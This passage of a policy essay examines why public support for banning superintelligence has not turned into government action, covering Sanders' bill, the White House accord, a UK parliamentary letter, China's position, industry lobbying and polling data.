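Axios reports that Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The issue has produced unusual alliances, and Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, have both campaigned against data centres.

The timing helped the bill's sponsors. The day before Data for Progress published its results, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Several researchers at leading laboratories publicly agreed with him. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that when the sponsors unveiled the full text on 23 September, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act.

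The bill is still unlikely to become law soon. Republicans control Congress, and if the bill has not passed when the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar's idea of a narrower bill for the next Congress suggests he does not expect the whole package to pass.

ITIF has opposed measures of this kind for years. In 2023 its Center for Data Innovation argued that fear of generative AI was following the same cycle of panic as fear of earlier technologies, and that lawmakers should be careful not to regulate too soon. People have often predicted disasters that never came, so the comparison is a fair warning. But it is weaker for AI than for most technologies, because so many of the people building it say it could kill everyone, which is unusual for a product.

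### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments to penalties. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed a set of such commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers AI in general, because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November.

Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. As in Illinois, the audits could help expose violations. But a voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty of its own, so a company that ignored its auditor would mainly risk embarrassment. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers with false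 promises, though that power was not designed to enforce AI safety commitments.

Companies have kept earlier promises unevenly. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues used companies' public disclosures to score 16 of them on commitments they had made to the White House from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53% overall but only 17% on protecting model weights from theft, although some companies may have done more than they disclosed. In Han and colleagues' model, voluntary commitments work because somebody punishes those who sign and then cheat, and the accord includes no such punishment.

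Trump's statements on AI have shifted. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October, five days after the accord, he announced an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he suggested, in remarks reported by Reuters, that he could accept guardrails as long as they did not leave America far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

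These statements can be reconciled, because Trump has become more willing to talk about the danger but still rejects anything that might make America lose its lead. His administration isn't opposed to all coercion, since it ordered the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos.

### The letter in London

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill on 8 September to ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. Three days later, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement.

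The government refused to support the bill. Its second reading was scheduled for 13 November, but bills that MPs introduce in this way rarely become law without the government's help.

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, defended not legislating by claiming that Britain has effectively banned superintelligence already (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He said that Britain lacks the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners but is unlikely to have committed a crime.

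A copyright claim would also be a poor deterrent to building superintelligence. The photo agency Getty Images sued the British company Stability AI for copying its pictures, then dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A company could avoid the same claim by renting computers abroad. The government has been trying to ease the shortage of data centres by attracting more of them.

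Burnham plans to make AI a priority at the G20 and to develop a global code covering its benefits and risks. That might eventually lead to an agreement, but a code without penalties would leave Britain in the same position as the White House.

### China's official line

Chinese leaders have publicly acknowledged the dangers of AI. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI brought risks China had never faced, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. That September, Chinese authorities published a safety framework that discussed the possibility of people losing control of AI.

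At the same time, the Chinese government aims for more than 90% of the country to use AI agents and smart devices by 2030, under a plan from August 2025. Chinese officials also argue that every country has a right to develop AI, that the United Nations should lead on governing it, and that rich countries should not keep it to themselves. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

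This position allows for an agreement on safety, but it fits badly with a coalition that denies chips to countries that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues concede that the US and Chinese governments are not yet concerned enough about superintelligence to accept their draft agreement. They wrote it partly so that one would be ready if that changed.

### Who loses and who gains

Governments often ignore majorities when each member of a small group has much more at stake than anyone else. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a ban would cost each of five AI companies $100 billion and be worth $5,000 to each of 260 million American adults. The public would gain $1.3 trillion and the companies would lose $500 billion, so the ban would be well worth having.

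Suppose one company can spend $100 million on lobbying to cut the chance of a ban by one percentage point. That saves it $1 billion on average, ten times what it spent. A voter whose letter to Congress raises the chance by one in ten million gains a twentieth of a cent on average. The company will lobby and most voters won't write, even though voters as a group have more to gain.

American gun law is a well-known example of a popular measure failing because its opponents cared more about it and voted accordingly. In April 2013, polls put public support for wider background checks on gun buyers at close to 90%, but a bill to introduce them won only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed.

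The AI industry has started to spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. But the industry is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports safeguards, although supporting safeguards is much weaker than supporting prison terms.

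The losses would also reach people with pensions. By late 2025, seven technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.

Governments also buy AI from the companies they might have to punish. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Two months later American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain, which may help to explain why ministers there don't want to threaten the industry with criminal law. In one respect government demand is a bigger obstacle than lobbying, because ministers will find it harder to give up something the armed forces say they need than to refuse a lobbyist.

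### Which explanation fits best

People who expect support for punishment to be weak give several reasons. The evidence separates voters from governments quite sharply.

| Explanation | Among voters | Among governments |
|---|---|---|
| They doubt the danger | Weak | Moderate |
| AI is not clearly a weapon | Weak | Weak |
| They would lose money | Mostly untested | Strong |
| They fear falling behind a rival | Moderate | Strong |
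| They distrust government power | Strong for coercive powers | Weak |

In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so doubt about the danger does not explain much of what voters think. But 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. A ban on superintelligence mainly addresses the risk of AI acting by itself, so voters may care more about punishing criminals and terrorists who misuse AI than about punishing its developers.

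Describing AI as a weapon seems to matter least to support. Between 60% and 69% of people supported a ban or pause without being told that AI was a weapon. That is only slightly lower than the 74% of Americans who, in a University of Maryland survey, wanted a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons with an international agency to enforce it. The comparison is rough because people in that survey read briefings and arguments from both sides. Support for the treaty had fallen from 81% in 2024.

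Calling AI a weapon could reduce support for restraint. Gallup found that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% when Gallup asked what the United States should do if other countries developed them first.

That 14-point rise is also the best sign that rivalry can change voters' minds. If mentioning a rival cut support for a superintelligence ban by the same amount, the Future of Life Institute's 69% would fall to 55%, still a majority. But most voters do not put rivalry first. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reported that 80% of respondents in a 2025 Gallup survey would keep safety rules even if they slowed AI down.

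Americans are less sure about acting with other countries, which a treaty would require. Fox News (2026) found that 51% favoured coordinating AI regulation with other countries and 49% favoured acting independently, including 6 in 10 Republicans. A domestic ban could therefore be more popular than an international one, but on its own it would let a rival catch up.

Distrust of government is the explanation most relevant to punishment. FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), from a free-speech organisation, reported that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI and the same share were concerned about the government regulating it. ITIF's results on Anthropic also suggest distrust of government. But 74% of people in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and the AI Policy Institute's voters preferred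 government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Voters seem to want the government to set rules but seem wary of letting officials decide whom to punish, which is a reason to make penalties follow automatically from a clear violation.

Rivalry and money explain governments' weak support for punishment better than the other reasons do. Trump cited China as the limit on what he would accept, and the countries with the most to gain from autonomous weapons resisted rules on them even though nobody doubted that they were weapons. Doubt about the danger also matters in the White House, at least sometimes. Public statements are imperfect evidence of motive, because a politician who wants to protect an industry can say the real worry is China.

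### How quickly support could change

Political support for harsh measures can grow quickly once leaders believe a forecast. On 16 March 2020, modellers at Imperial College London predicted that Covid would kill about 510,000 people in Britain if the government did nothing, and around 250,000 under its existing approach. By then, officials had reported 55 deaths. A week later the prime minister ordered people to stay at home, and police could soon fine them for going out without a good reason. YouGov found that 93% of the public supported the measures.

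During the Covid pandemic, ministers acted mainly on predicted deaths, and voters accepted penalties for people who had not infected anyone. It helped that everybody could see hospitals filling up in northern Italy. There is no comparable early example of the harm superintelligence could cause.

Opinion on AI has also moved quickly where people feel its effects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reported that opposition to new data centres nearby had risen 12 points within months, to 61%. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) saw little sign that the strictest state proposals would advance, but New York and Texas later paused permits for large data centres. Annenberg found that people's broader views of AI had barely changed, so concern about nearby data centres probably drove the shift, rather than fear of extinction.

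A few leaders have more influence over superintelligence policy than millions of voters do. Voters in both American parties already say they want restraint, and if an American president and a Chinese leader became frightened, they could begin negotiating without more evidence of public support. Trump went from talking of a "hoax" to an accord in 15 days, although the accord required little of the companies.

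Keeping that support is harder. England lifted most of its Covid restrictions within two years, after many people had tired of them and the prime minister had held gatherings that broke his own rules. A halt to superintelligence might have to last for decades, through changes of government and long periods when nothing visibly goes wrong.
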